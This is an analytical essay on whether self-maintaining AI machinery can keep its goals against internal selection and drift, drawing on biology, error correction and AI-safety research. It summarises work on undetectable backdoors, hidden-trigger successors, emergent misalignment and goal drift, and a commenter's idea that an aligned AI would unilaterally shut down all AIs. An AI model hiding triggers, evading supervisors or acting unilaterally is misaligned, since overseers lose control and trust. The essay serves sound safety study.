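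This removes selection between whole systems but not selection inside one. Bostrom recognized that his singleton would also have to regulate its domestic affairs so that no internal challenge could arise. He expected this to involve changing the fitness of the agents within it and perhaps banning the most dangerous kinds. A year later, *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defined a singleton as able to prevent any threat to its supremacy, internal or external, and to effectively control the major features of its domain. It may still contain a great variety of independent agents with different goals. Landry and Ellen can therefore accept nearly everything Bostrom says about singletons but deny that self-sufficient machinery could remain one.

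A commenter who answered Ellen on a forum relied on the singleton's goals instead of its lack of rivals. The commenter argued that a sufficiently aligned and intelligent AI would notice that selection for its own growth was going to kill people, would not want that, and would choose another policy. Conditions on Earth would then depend on its deliberate decisions, not on selection effects. The commenter added that the first AI might need to act only once, by designing a successor so robust that its copies would suffer practically no corruption until the end of the universe. Ellen replied that this assumes the ability in dispute, because an AI may sincerely want a safe outcome and still be unable to trace what its own parts are doing to the world.

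The same commenter thought that an aligned AI would, as a last resort, shut down itself and every other AI. This argument works even if the convergence argument is correct. In the discussion under *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, somebody compared such an AI to a villager who has been a good neighbour for years, is bitten by a werewolf, and learns that he will kill everyone he loves at the next full moon, so he kills himself first. If people can work out that alignment will not last, so can a superintelligence that shares their aims. An opponent replied that an AI might give up the impossible goal and pursue another, such as building better AIs, but an AI that would do so did not care enough about people in the first place.

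A bigger difficulty is that the AI would have to reach its conclusion and act on it before its goals had drifted too far for it to care. Shutdown would give people a way to survive having built the machinery, but it would not be a counterexample to convergence as Ellen defines it, which covers only machinery that persists.

### A population inside the singleton

Linda Linsefors, who organises the AI Safety Camp research programme with Ellen, used to think that a lone AI would face no selection. In a discussion under *A taxonomy of: What end-goal are "we" aiming for?*, Linsefors argued instead that anything clever enough to be a general intelligence is probably complex enough to have semi-independent parts that can compete with each other. The same applies to an alliance of AIs acting as one.

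Ellen added examples from the human body. Stretches of DNA that copy themselves around the genome, virus particles and cancer cells all undergo selection inside one person, though it would be strange to call any of them an agent. Machine components might likewise multiply alone, as a computer virus does, or in packages, such as a program together with the hardware it runs on. Other writers give similar descriptions without sharing Ellen's conclusion. Müller and colleagues define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can evolve, and *Decomposing Agency*, an essay on what future agents may be like, rejects the common assumption that they will be indivisible in the way people are.

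This argument answers the objection that a single AI contains no population, but it doesn't show that selection inside the AI would be strong. One reason to expect less selection than in a body is that cells divide by themselves, while a factory makes a new bearing only when a scheduling system orders one. Most parts of a machine economy would multiply only through such decisions, so the process looks more like breeding than like the growth of a tumour.

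Selection could still occur if those decisions rely on mistaken information. Suppose the machinery runs several versions of a diagnostic program to find out which software needs replacing, and one version tends to attribute its own faults to the programs around it. The machinery will replace that version less often than the others, so that version will become more common, even though it contains no representation of its own survival. How common it becomes depends on how soon another part of the system detects the pattern. Animals have faced a version of this problem for hundreds of millions of years, and biologists know a good deal about how they cope.

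### Selfish genetic elements

Selection continues among the parts of even a well-integrated organism. An animal's genes mostly prosper together, because each reaches the next generation only if the animal reproduces. Exceptions include selfish genetic elements, which Ågren and Clark (2018), in *Selfish genetic elements*, define as segments of DNA that can enhance their own transmission at the expense of other genes, even when the organism gains nothing or suffers. Biologists first saw examples almost a century ago and long regarded them as oddities. According to Larracuente, Gould and Dyer (2026), in *Highlighting the genetics of natural and synthetic selfish elements*, biologists now find them across the tree of life.

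A gene drive shows how large the conflict can be. A gene on one of two paired chromosomes normally has an even chance of entering each egg or sperm, but a driving gene improves its odds, for example by disabling sperm that lack it. Suppose carriers pass the gene to a fraction *k* of their offspring, and it reduces their fertility by a fraction *h*. While the gene is rare, its numbers multiply by 2*k*(1 − *h*) each generation. If *k* is 95 per cent, the gene can spread even if it cuts fertility by 47 per cent.

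Yet most animals carry few genes that halve their fertility. Such a drive makes the rest of the genome less likely to be passed on and gives it no benefit in return, so a mutation elsewhere that disables the driving gene will also tend to spread. *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* (Scott and West, 2019) modelled this contest and found that the more a selfish element harms the individual, the likelier its suppression becomes and the faster suppression spreads. Selection also favours selfish elements with greater effects on the individual, which exposes them to suppression. In these models, the interest of the majority of genes generally prevails over a small "cabal", whatever the size of the genome, the mutation rate or the sophistication of the selfish genes.

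Suppression is not universal. According to *Ancient gene drives*, a driving gene usually spreads to the whole population, is suppressed by other genes, or decays as harmful mutations build up. But some drives have apparently stayed at stable frequencies in wild populations for hundreds of thousands of years.

These findings are encouraging for a singleton trying to preserve its own integrity. Components that badly damaged the machinery would harm most other components, which would therefore benefit from countermeasures. The findings are much less encouraging for people, because the models predict suppression in proportion to the harm done to the organism, and people are not part of the organism once the machinery is self-sufficient. This mechanism would not suppress a component that made the air unbreathable without hindering any other component.

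### Cancer in large animals

Petillo compares growth-oriented variants to cancer cells. One might expect the danger from such variants to rise with the number of parts in a system, and a planet-wide system would have an enormous number.

If each of an animal's *N* cells had an independent chance *p* of starting a cancer during its life, the animal's chance of avoiding cancer would be (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. Suppose one person in three gets cancer. At the same risk per cell, an animal with 1,000 times as many cells would be practically certain to get it, and an animal with a thousandth as many would have about a 1 in 2,500 chance. Whales weigh about 1,000 times as much as people and mice about 1,000 times less, yet whales get much less cancer than this predicts and mice get much more, as *Trans-Scale Insights into Variability in Radiation Cancer Risk* recounts. This mismatch is called Peto's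 paradox, after the epidemiologist Richard Peto. Within a species, the expected pattern does hold. Lynch (2025), in *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*, notes that taller people get more cancer than shorter ones and that the risk rises with age.

Biologists argued about Peto's paradox throughout 2025. Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, found that larger species have more cancer than smaller ones in all four major classes of land vertebrates, and concluded that the evidence does not support the paradox. Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025), in *Paradoxical indeed*, accused them of misunderstanding it, since Peto predicted that risk should scale with the number of cells, and the paradox does not require that size make no difference. Simons (2025), in *Peto's paradox's relevance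 is off the scale*, similarly argued that the predicted increase is so large that finding a small one is hardly evidence against the paradox.

Both camps in this dispute accept that control of cell growth can improve as animals evolve. Butler and colleagues themselves found that birds and mammals evolved better control as their bodies changed in size. A whale has about 1,000 times as many cells as a human, so for it to have our risk of cancer, each of its cells must be about 1,000 times less likely to start one. Most of that improvement did evolve. Elephants, for example, carry 20 copies of *TP53*, a gene that helps to suppress tumours, and the slower metabolism of large animals may also reduce mutations. Having more parts therefore does not automatically mean having less control over them.

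The cancers that animals still get also don't show how effective suppression could be. *Towards a more robust comparative oncology* explains that anticancer defences use energy and trade off against other functions, so cancer can still arise. Natural selection favoured only as much protection as helped animals to reproduce. An AI that valued human survival highly could devote much more of its resources to suppression, provided that it had no competitors to worry about. Bostrom's argument is useful again for that condition.

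But an animal species can survive when the defences of some individuals fail. Linsefors lists the human defences against cancer: cells that mostly do not defect, an immune system, medicine, and the fact that a fatal cancer kills only its host and does not spread to other people. Linsefors considers the last very important, because a singleton would lack it. Evolution improved the whale's defences by eliminating countless animals with worse ones. A singleton's defences could not improve this way, because there is only one singleton.

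A singleton might recover some of this protection by dividing itself up. Bostrom suggested that a good singleton could deliberately maintain different societies and regional variety to reduce the danger of going wrong everywhere at once. A system of machines could similarly keep its regions apart, shut down a corrupted region and rebuild it from a sound one. To prevent the regions from competing, the system would have to decide centrally which regions to copy, using a better criterion than how fast each was growing.

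### How bodies suppress competition among cells

Animals descend from cells that once lived and reproduced alone. Biologists call the formation of bodies from such cells a major evolutionary transition, and they have worked out several of the ways a body keeps its cells from competing. In *Evolutionary AI Control*, Cadotte (2026) applies their results to populations of AI agents.

In 1987 Leo Buss treated the lineages of cells within a body as populations under selection, and described what restrains them. Many cells lose much of their ability to divide once they specialise. Many animals also set aside the cells that will produce eggs and sperm early in development, so a skin cell that multiplies wildly still cannot pass its traits to the animal's young. Richard Michod and Denis Roze added other mechanisms, including cells that destroy themselves on cue and bottlenecks that let only a few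 cells into the next generation. Steven Frank analysed mutual policing, in which members of a group restrain one another's attempts to gain an advantage. Effective policing reduces the gains from competing within the group, which makes cooperation more worthwhile.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, whose framework Boudry and Friederich borrowed, calls the resulting parts "de-Darwinized". They still vary and multiply, but the body has weakened the conditions under which selection among them could have much effect. An animal usually starts from a single fertilised egg, so its cells are almost identical at first and selection has little variation to act on. When the animal dies, nearly all the variants that arose in its tissues die too, so a cancer must normally evolve anew in each body.

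Engineers could copy some of this by denying most components any influence over how many replacements the machinery makes, and by periodically rebuilding each installation from a small, carefully checked design. But self-sufficient learning machinery, as Ellen defines it, has no natural lifespan and keeps accumulating changes, like a body that never dies and never starts again from one cell. A complete rebuild would remove both the harmful variants and everything useful the machinery had learned, unless somebody or something could tell the two apart.

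Cadotte distinguishes *reproductive suppression*, which limits how much a lineage grows, from *reproductive closure*, which blocks every route by which unauthorised descendants could arise, inherit traits and reproduce in turn. For software, these routes include copying, branching, moving to another computer and passing on working notes. Closure is hard to achieve, and cancer shows how cells can evade many separate controls. Michod and Roze also found that variants may evolve ways around a constraint, and that new constraints may then evolve in response.

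### How much removal is enough

Imperfect policing can still work. The threshold for the resetting routine also applies to removal. A variant with an advantage *s* per generation spreads only if (1 + *s*)(1 − *c*) is more than 1, where *c* is now the fraction of its copies that the machinery finds and removes. The fraction that must be removed to stop the variant from spreading rises with its advantage, but slowly.

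| Variant's advantage per generation | Share of copies that must go |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | just over 9 per cent |
| 100 per cent (doubling) | over 50 per cent |
| Tenfold multiplication | over 90 per cent |
| Hundredfold multiplication | over 99 per cent |

If a part's advantage is finite, controlling it does not require removing every copy. This is a difficulty for step 5, the claim that the control needed always exceeds what any system can have.

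The proponents' best answer is that *c* differs between variants, and the variants with a low *c* are left to spread. Suppose there are 1,000 copies of various variants, all with a 10 per cent advantage. In each generation, the machinery removes 20 per cent of 999 of them and their descendants, but only 1 per cent of the remaining copy's line, because it happens to resemble a legitimate component. The average removal rate starts at almost 20 per cent, more than twice the rate the condition seems to require. The total falls to about 31 after 34 generations, and anybody watching it would conclude that policing was working. It then rises, passing 1,000 again by generation 82, and practically all of those copies are descended from the one that was hard to detect.

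This calculation follows the average case, and a lone copy with so small a net advantage would more often than not die out by chance. But machinery that ran billions of components would provide many chances for one to survive. The example also holds *c* fixed, whereas an intelligent system could change its methods once the total stopped falling. Rapid growth is a warning sign, because a variant that multiplies takes up space, power or processor time that other components were using. Ofria's last filter in Avida relied on this sign. Such a filter would catch runaway replication but do little about a component that stayed within its quota and slowly poisoned a river.

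Cadotte identifies further ways that controls that look adequate can fail. One is that the removal condition covers only the descendants of existing variants, while ordinary components keep producing new ones. Suppose the ordinary population grows by 5 per cent per generation and produces one new variant for every million of its members, while each existing variant leaves only 0.9 successors. Every variant lineage is dying out, but variants settle at about seven per million ordinary components, so their number also grows by 5 per cent per generation. If the damage to a habitat depends on the number of harmful components, it can keep increasing as the machinery expands, even though their share stays constant.

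Controls can also fail in combination. Two lineages that would each decline alone may grow together if each helps the other to reproduce. Cadotte gives a case in which either of two sets of rules would eliminate a population, but alternating between them doubles it every generation. This could happen in a system with two types of component, A and B. Under the first rules, each A makes two Bs and then disappears, while Bs disappear without reproducing. Under the second, each B makes two As and then disappears, while As disappear without reproducing. Either set of rules, if kept, eliminates all the components within two generations. Alternating between them turns one A into two Bs, then four As, then eight Bs.

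These cases mean that a singleton could not make itself safe by testing its components one at a time. They do not prove that control must fail. Cadotte aims to establish conditions under which control succeeds, by checking interactions and rule changes as well as individual lineages.

### Whose immune system

A third participant in the discussion with Linsefors and Ellen proposed building an AI that would act as a kind of immune system, solely to supervise the other AIs, or the components of one AI, and prevent natural selection from starting among them. Only the high-level goal of preventing runaway selection would then need to be copied faithfully.

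The commenter recognized the main weakness. One would ordinarily expect replication to win an arms race, because a single failure of the immune system is enough. The commenter hoped that enough oversight could prevent the race from starting, but concluded that this depends on whether an AI can predict or control its own future innovations indefinitely.

An immune system that must win every time can have an excellent chance of doing so, but only if it improves fast enough and does not decay. If the chance that a fatal variant escapes stays at 1 per cent per century, failure is more likely than not after 69 centuries and certain eventually. Bostrom suggested that a singleton spread across a galaxy could tighten its standards for reproduction as technology advanced, so that the chance of defection approached zero. The risk would also have to fall fast enough. If it were 1 per cent in the first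 century, a half of 1 per cent in the second, a third of 1 per cent in the third and so on, failure would still be certain eventually, though its probability would be only about 13 per cent after a million centuries. If the risk halved every century, the probability of failure would never reach 2 per cent.

Ellen asked whom the system would protect. Immune systems evolved because the animals that had them survived more often. An immune system for the benefit of people would have to protect bystanders, which might well make its host less efficient, and Ellen asked whether it would withstand selection. The commenter agreed that natural selection would not produce such a system and that someone would have to build it on purpose.

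*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* sharpens the contrast with cancer. A tumour kills the body it grows in, whereas components that favour growth may help the machinery maintain itself in more kinds of surroundings. In that respect they would resemble beneficial gut bacteria. The immune system would have to remove variants that benefit its host, solely because they harm others.

A singleton has an advantage over competing AIs. With no rivals, it cannot be replaced by a more efficient system for devoting too many resources to human safety. Selection between hosts would therefore not erode its immune system, but would not repair it either. Inside the singleton, any variant that weakened the immune system, or changed what it treats as harmful, would make it easier for the variants it had been removing to persist. The immune system is also made of components that wear out, learn and need replacing,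 and its standards have to be preserved each time those components are copied.

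## Error correction and the copying of goals

Computers can copy stored data almost perfectly, including any written standard for what an AI's internal immune system should remove. They do this by *error correction*, which means storing or sending more data than the message needs and using the extra data to find and undo unwanted changes. This would nearly settle the dispute over value drift if a machine's goals were simply data, but Ellen and Landry think they are not, and their critics partly agree.

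### How digital copies stay accurate

The simplest method is to keep several copies of each bit and use the majority value. Suppose each copy has a probability *p* of being wrong, independently of the others. The majority of three copies is wrong only if at least two are wrong, which has a probability of 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. If *p* is one in a thousand, that is about three in a million. With five copies, at least three must be wrong, which happens about once in a hundred million.

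These figures depend heavily on the copies failing independently. Suppose that one time in 100,000, a single cause, such as a fire or a bug in the program that writes the copies, ruins them all.

| Copies | Majority wrong, independent errors only | Majority wrong, with the shared cause added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 990 |
| 3 | 3 in a million | 13 in a million |
| 5 | 1 in 100 million | 10 in a million |
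| 7 | 1 in 29 billion | 10 in a million |

Keeping more than five copies brings no further benefit. Further improvement requires making shared causes of error rarer, for example by keeping the copies on different continents and on different kinds of equipment.

The machinery must also refresh its copies. If each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going bad every year and nothing repairs it, it has about a 50% chance of being bad after 700 years. But if the machinery compared nine copies every year and rewrote any that disagreed with the majority, the chance of losing the data within a billion years would be about 1 in 8,000.

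Full copies are a wasteful form of protection, as Claude Shannon proved in 1948. A channel that flips each bit with probability *p* has a capacity of

1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits of message for every bit that passes through it. At any rate below capacity, a suitable code working on long enough blocks can make the chance of error as small as anyone likes. At any rate above capacity, no code can. When *p* is one in a thousand, the capacity is about 0.989, so in principle slightly more than 1.2 per cent of extra data is enough. Keeping three copies adds 200 per cent and still leaves some errors.

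Often a computer only has to detect the damage and fetch a fresh copy. It can detect damage with a checksum, a short number that it calculates from a file's contents and stores. A 32-bit checksum misses about one in four billion random changes to the file. Longer, cryptographic checksums also detect deliberate tampering, as long as the tamperer cannot replace the stored checksum too.

### Checking the checkers

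The circuits that compare copies can fail, and so can whatever checks those circuits. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026) describes this regress in several fields. A measuring instrument must be calibrated against a standard that also needs calibration, and the enzymes that repair DNA are encoded by genes that can mutate.

Von Neumann found a way out for computers. As the futurist Anders Sandberg tells it in the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *What Happens After Superintelligence?*, people had told von Neumann that a bigger computer would never work because some of its valves would always be broken. He proved that three logic gates and a majority vote could do the work of one gate more reliably. Since voting gates break as well, his full scheme carries every signal on a bundle of wires, and each wire gets its own voter, which takes the majority of three wires from the bundle.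 If a voter fails with probability ε and a share η of the wires is wrong, the share after the next vote is

η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If voters fail one time in a thousand, the share of wrong wires settles at about 0.1003 per cent, however long the computation runs, because a faulty voter spoils only one wire and the next round of voting repairs it. If voters fail more than one time in six, the wires drift toward half right and half wrong, and the signal is lost. Below that threshold, the designer can make the majority as reliable as desired by adding wires to the bundle.

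A system of checkers does not need a perfect checker at the top. Similarly, since the nineteenth century, toolmakers have made flat surfaces without a flat surface to copy, by working three plates against one another in pairs. Two plates can fit together if one bulges and the other is hollow, but three can all fit one another only if they are flat.

A gate's correct output for given inputs doesn't change over time, and neither does what counts as flat.

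### Error thresholds in cells and factories

Copying is much harder for living things. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how long a self-copying molecule can be before errors destroy it. Suppose it has *L* units, copies each correctly with probability *q*, and reproduces σ times as fast as its mutants do on average. A fraction *q*<sup>*L*</sup> of its copies are perfect, so it persists only if σ*q*<sup>*L*</sup> is greater than 1. Otherwise, its mutants displace it. That limits its length to roughly ln σ / (1 − *q*). A molecule that reproduces twice as fast as its mutants and makes one error per 100 units can have about 69 units. With one error per 10,000, it can have about 6,900.

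Eigen's threshold makes the origin of life puzzling, because accurate copying requires enzymes, but a molecule long enough to encode them requires accurate copying. Machines don't have this problem because engineers can build in error correction from the start. If a trillion-bit design suffered one uncorrected error for every 10<sup>20</sup> bits copied, only one copy in 100 million would contain an error.

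So in well-built machinery, the growth-favouring parts of step 3 would have to come almost entirely from learning, redesign and faulty manufacture. Very poor copying would not support the convergence argument either, because the machinery would break down before it took over anything.

Even a perfect design can also be built with errors. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (Kowald, 2016) compares a self-replicating space probe to a cell's ribosomes, the structures that build proteins. Ribosomes are partly made of proteins, so their mistakes can end up in the next generation of ribosomes. In models from the 1970s, the error rate settles at a steady level if ribosomes are accurate enough. If they aren't, each generation is worse than the last until protein production collapses, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Machines that cut, weld and assemble other machines could deteriorate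 in the same way even if their software stayed intact.

Kowald illustrates this with a probe that loses 5 per cent of its function in each generation and can no longer reproduce once it is down to a tenth. That happens after 45 generations, so if the stars are five light years apart, the probes never get further than 225 light years from home. Kowald accepts that engineers could build a probe accurate enough to avoid this but thinks they would not bother, because quality checks take time and equipment, and beings who live for a few millennia at most would rather have quick results from nearby stars. This reasoning does not extend to self-sufficient machinery, which would have good reason to run the checks if it had goals of its own to preserve.

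### Whether space probes would mutate

Kowald was trying to explain why we have never seen an alien probe. Self-replicating probes could spread across the galaxy in a few million years, so if any civilisation had ever launched one, its descendants should be here. Another proposed explanation is that probes mutate and some mutants prey on the rest, keeping their numbers down. The dispute over this idea is the closest the scientific literature comes to a debate about the long-term evolution of self-sufficient machinery.

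Most of the work on copying errors in self-replicating probes concerns what mutants would do. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, argues that mutants that prey on the original probes could not wipe them out in unbounded space, because the originals have a head start in every direction and the predators must stop to reproduce. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, simulated predators and originals spreading through a network of stars and found many stable equilibria in which plenty of the originals survived.

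Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, changed one assumption and got a very different result. Foxes starve without rabbits, but a mutant probe could still mine asteroids. With *x* original probes and *y* mutants, their equations are

d*x*/d*t* = α*x* − β*xy* − *Bx*

d*y*/d*t* = δ*xy* − γ*y* + *Ay* + *Bx*

Here α is the originals' growth rate, β is the rate at which mutants consume them, δ is how much the mutants gain from consuming them, γ is the mutants' death rate, *A* is the mutants' growth rate from mining, and *B* is the mutation rate. If *A* is greater than γ, the originals die out and the mutants keep multiplying. In the example that Chen and colleagues plot, this happens even though the mutants' net growth rate from mining alone is 0.75, compared with 0.99 for the originals. The result also holds if the mutation happened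 only once and *B* is zero afterward.

Chen and colleagues advise against a kill switch that disables any probe that no longer recognises its own kind. The switch links recognising kin to gathering resources, so a single mutation is more likely to disturb both and produce a predator that eats only the original probes. Their concern is that the probes might stop spreading, rather than that they might spread out of control, but the general point is useful. A safeguard can itself mutate, and its connections to other components determine what else goes wrong when it does.

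This model closely resembles step 6, in which parts that serve their own growth replace the rest. But it assumes the mutation occurs and gives the original probes no way to respond. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, disputes that assumption because he expects error-correcting codes, together with a limit on the number of generations, to prevent both mutation and error catastrophe. Machinery that has to maintain itself indefinitely cannot have such a limit, so the codes alone would have to prevent both.

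In 2012, Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, similarly argued that computers can compare redundant copies of a code, making substantive mutation many orders of magnitude rarer than in living things. A probe could carry instructions to spread as fast as possible at first and produce welfare later, and those instructions might take up only a billionth of its storage.

### The case for lasting goals

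Shulman later developed the idea with Lukas Finnveden and Jess Riedel in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They argue that general AI, by which they mean systems that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, would make it feasible to build institutions that faithfully pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They do not predict that anyone will build such institutions.

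The institution would preserve minds as well as texts. The Bible's writers didn't record enough of their views for anyone to find out what they would say about a moral problem raised by new technology. A stored AI that had spent a long time learning what the institution's founders meant could answer questions about cases they never considered. Error correction would keep this AI unchanged in storage and protect its computations. The hardware for voting at each step of a computation would have to grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of operations.

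Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that error correction cannot protect a system from unpredictable changes that come from processing data correctly. An AI that acts in the world has to learn facts and revise its rules of thumb. People seem to hold their values as a mixture of habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, and if an AI did the same, learning could shift its values. A goal also depends on the concepts used to state it, and the meaning of those concepts can change as the AI's picture of the world changes.

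Their remedy is to limit the power of any system that has been running and learning for a long time. For an unfamiliar or high-stakes decision, the institution would start the original AI from storage, brief it and ask for a judgement. It could also brief several copies differently and have them debate the answer. Systems doing routine work would return to a tested state at frequent intervals. An AI that has to research one subject for years cannot be reset this way, so copies that had spent much less time on the subject would have to approve each new design. Other AIs would test the researcher in simulated crises and examine its internal workings. If some line of thought kept changing the AIs' values, the institution could forbid it, and in the extreme case could halt philosophy or technology altogether.

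The paper concludes that such an institution could more likely than not eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to. It assumes that somebody has already aligned human-level AI, and that the institution dominates the world and can therefore use slow and wasteful safeguards. Landry's argument grants both assumptions, since it is supposed to hold even for a well-aligned singleton. The conclusion therefore directly challenges his argument, but only about goals, because an institution whose aims never changed could still misjudge what its factories were doing to the air. The safeguards would also work equally well at preserving a bad goal.

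Sandberg suggested on the Future of Life Institute Podcast that AI may have a reliability threshold comparable to von Neumann's. If AI systems made errors at a rate below this threshold, developers could combine them into much more reliable ones. He said that nobody knows where the threshold lies but that AI might cross it within a few years.

An agent that makes an error in one step out of a thousand has an even chance of completing about 690 steps without one. If three such agents voted on every step and erred independently, they would have an even chance of completing about 230,000. But if a tenth of each agent's errors were common to all three, the figure would fall below 7,000. Copies of one model share their training and probably many of their blind spots, so the lower figure is the better guide. Voting also works best on questions with a checkable answer, and Sandberg himself distinguishes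 being reliable from being predictable. A child can rely on a good parent without being able to predict their actions. Whether a system is still faithful to its goal is also a question of reliability, and comparing its outputs with those of a copy will not always answer it.

### What codes leave unprotected

Landry first replies that alignment is itself a form of error correction. Any method of keeping an AI aligned must compare what the AI does, or would do, with some reference and correct the difference. Landry and Ellen then argue that correction becomes harder at every step from bits to goals.

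Ellen illustrates this with the layers of a computer system. At the lowest layer, redundant copies correct stray bit flips. At the next, checksums detect when interference has garbled a packet of data sent between two machines. Neither method catches a malicious application whose bits are all stored and transmitted correctly, so engineers need virus scanners, which look for known patterns. At a higher layer still, a neural network can learn something harmful from correctly stored data, and there may be no known pattern to look for. Success in correcting errors at one layer is little evidence of success at the next, because each layer defines errors differently.

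The best support for the claim that some errors are practically undetectable from behaviour comes from cryptography. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) showed how a malicious trainer could hide a backdoor so well that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test of the model's behaviour would find even one input on which it differed from a clean model. A checksum would expose the tampering if the owner had the clean model to compare with, but a newly trained model has no clean original. However, somebody has to design such a backdoor carefully, and nobody has shown that learning or selection would produce one by accident.

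*Increasingly bizarre typos?*, an essay on slips of the mind, reaches the opposite conclusion about layers. It predicts that future AIs will have deeper thought processes than ours and will associate even more loosely related ideas, but that error correction will keep them from making ever stranger mistakes. This is plausible for slips, which the system would recognise as mistakes if it looked again. The prediction is less reassuring about a change in values, because a system that checked its conclusions against its new values would find nothing wrong.

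A learning system also has to change. Ellen saw a contradiction in Shulman's probes, which must adapt to new planets and yet keep comparing their code with the original. Once they keep some differences in order to learn, they can no longer use the original to decide which to keep. A rival group could also launch probes with looser checks, which would adapt faster. Shulman answered that Ellen had overstated his claim about the error-correcting codes. He said they ensure that the same programs will still be available after eons to evaluate later changes. They do not cover everything that might change through learning, but he thought the rest could be stable for other reasons.

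Landry objected to the idea that a tiny directive could steer a vast system, comparing it to one person trying to command 100,000 people who are all shouting at one another in an auditorium. A directive's small size doesn't by itself rule out control, since a short password can control access to an enormous database. But the password works because engineers built the whole database to depend on it. A directive would similarly need the rest of the machinery to keep operating according to it through every later change.

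Checking takes time as well. To find out what new code does, the machinery has to run it, and the code may have effects before the inspection is over. The machinery can't pause everything during an inspection, because the inspector itself must keep running. This delay matters more the faster a problem grows. A variant that doubled every hour without limit would grow nearly 17-million-fold between daily inspections, whereas one that doubled every year would grow by only 6 per cent between monthly ones. The machinery could keep new code at an isolated site until it passed, but this would slow its learning, and no test site reproduces every effect the code will have in the outside world.

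Finally, Ellen argues that the inspector must itself keep changing. It needs upgrades to assess new kinds of component, and each upgrade is a new variant that something must inspect. Von Neumann's result does not resolve this version of the regress, because his voters restore a gate to a function that the designer fixed in advance, and a learning inspector has no such function to return to.

Ellen and Landry therefore show that error-correcting codes are not enough, which Finnveden and colleagues had already conceded. But Ellen and Landry don't show that supervision, testing and resets must also fail. To do that, they would have to compare how quickly new variants arise with how well supervisors can judge them, and they list difficulties without giving the numbers for that comparison. Finnveden and colleagues' "more likely than not" is an informed guess, because nobody has run the institution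 they describe for even a decade.

### Applying an old goal to new cases

Error correction can preserve the text of a goal without settling how to interpret it. Suppose the machinery's original instruction is to keep the air fit for people to breathe, and every letter of it survives. Centuries later, some people have altered lungs that tolerate much more carbon dioxide, while others live in sealed habitats and want the factories outside to run at full capacity. The text does not determine how much these people's needs count, and two AIs with identical copies but different experience could disagree about it without an error in either. A majority vote would identify the more common reading, which may not be the one the founders would have chosen.

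Starting up the original AI works well as long as a short briefing is enough. But other systems have to prepare that briefing, and they can influence the original's judgment by leaving things out. Briefing several copies differently makes this harder. The more the world has changed, however, the more the original has to learn before it can judge anything, and a briefing that covered a thousand years of science would expose it to much of the learning that the reset was meant to avoid. An institution could avoid this problem by slowing change in the world, but machinery that keeps innovating cannot. A perfect memory of its original goals therefore helps such machinery less the faster it learns.

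### Handing a goal to a redesigned successor

Goals have to survive redesign as well as new situations. An AI that builds a better AI is creating a new design rather than an exact copy, so it needs some reason to believe that the new AI will pursue the same ends. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff (2013) studied an idealised version of this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. A tiling agent approves the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which do the same in turn, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

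Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that the action serves its goal, and that its successor will follow the same rule. Before building the successor, the agent must prove that whatever the successor does will serve the goal. It can't examine every future decision, so it has to prove in general that any action the successor proves will serve the goal really will. If both use the same formal system, the agent has to show within that system that the system's own proofs can be trusted. Löb's theorem rules this out, because a consistent system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove "if *X* is provable, then *X* is true" only when it can already prove *X*. The agent could trust a successor with a weaker system, but that successor could trust only a still weaker one, so the simplest designs lose some reasoning power at every handover.

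Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle, but they left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should decide whether to modify itself. Their result shows the failure of a natural method for proving that a successor will keep the same goals. This gives some support to uncontainability, but it is not evidence that the goals would change. Engineers routinely trust new designs based on tests, and an AI could do the same.

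Testing a successor is harder when it is more capable than its testers. Finnveden and colleagues propose making each new system only slightly stronger than its testers and giving the testers more computing power. The testers still could not produce some inputs. For example, a successor might plan to misbehave only when it sees the factors of a particular huge number, which the testers have no means of finding. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising the system whenever such an input appears and examining its internal workings for signs of the plan.

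### Value drift in learning systems

Language models already show several kinds of drift, even though people train and reset them. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. When asked selected questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class, the effect disappeared. The apparent intention behind the code therefore affected what the model learned, and a list of approved skills would not have captured that.

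*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues, 2025) shows how a model could pass traits to its successor through training data. The researchers instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. Misalignment spread in the same way, even after the researchers had filtered out numbers with bad associations. Someone checking the training data would have found nothing wrong with it. The effect appeared only when both models came from the same base model, so a successor built from a different one would probably not inherit traits this way.

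Drift can also occur without retraining. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike, Donoway, Bartsch and Hobbhahn gave agents a goal in a simulated trading firm and then exposed them to competing pressures. The best agent kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments), but every model drifted somewhat. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) repeated the test with newer models, which mostly withstood direct pressure. Many still drifted when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, because they continued the pattern in its record of past actions. In machinery whose parts constantly take over one another's work, drift could spread this way without anything copying itself.

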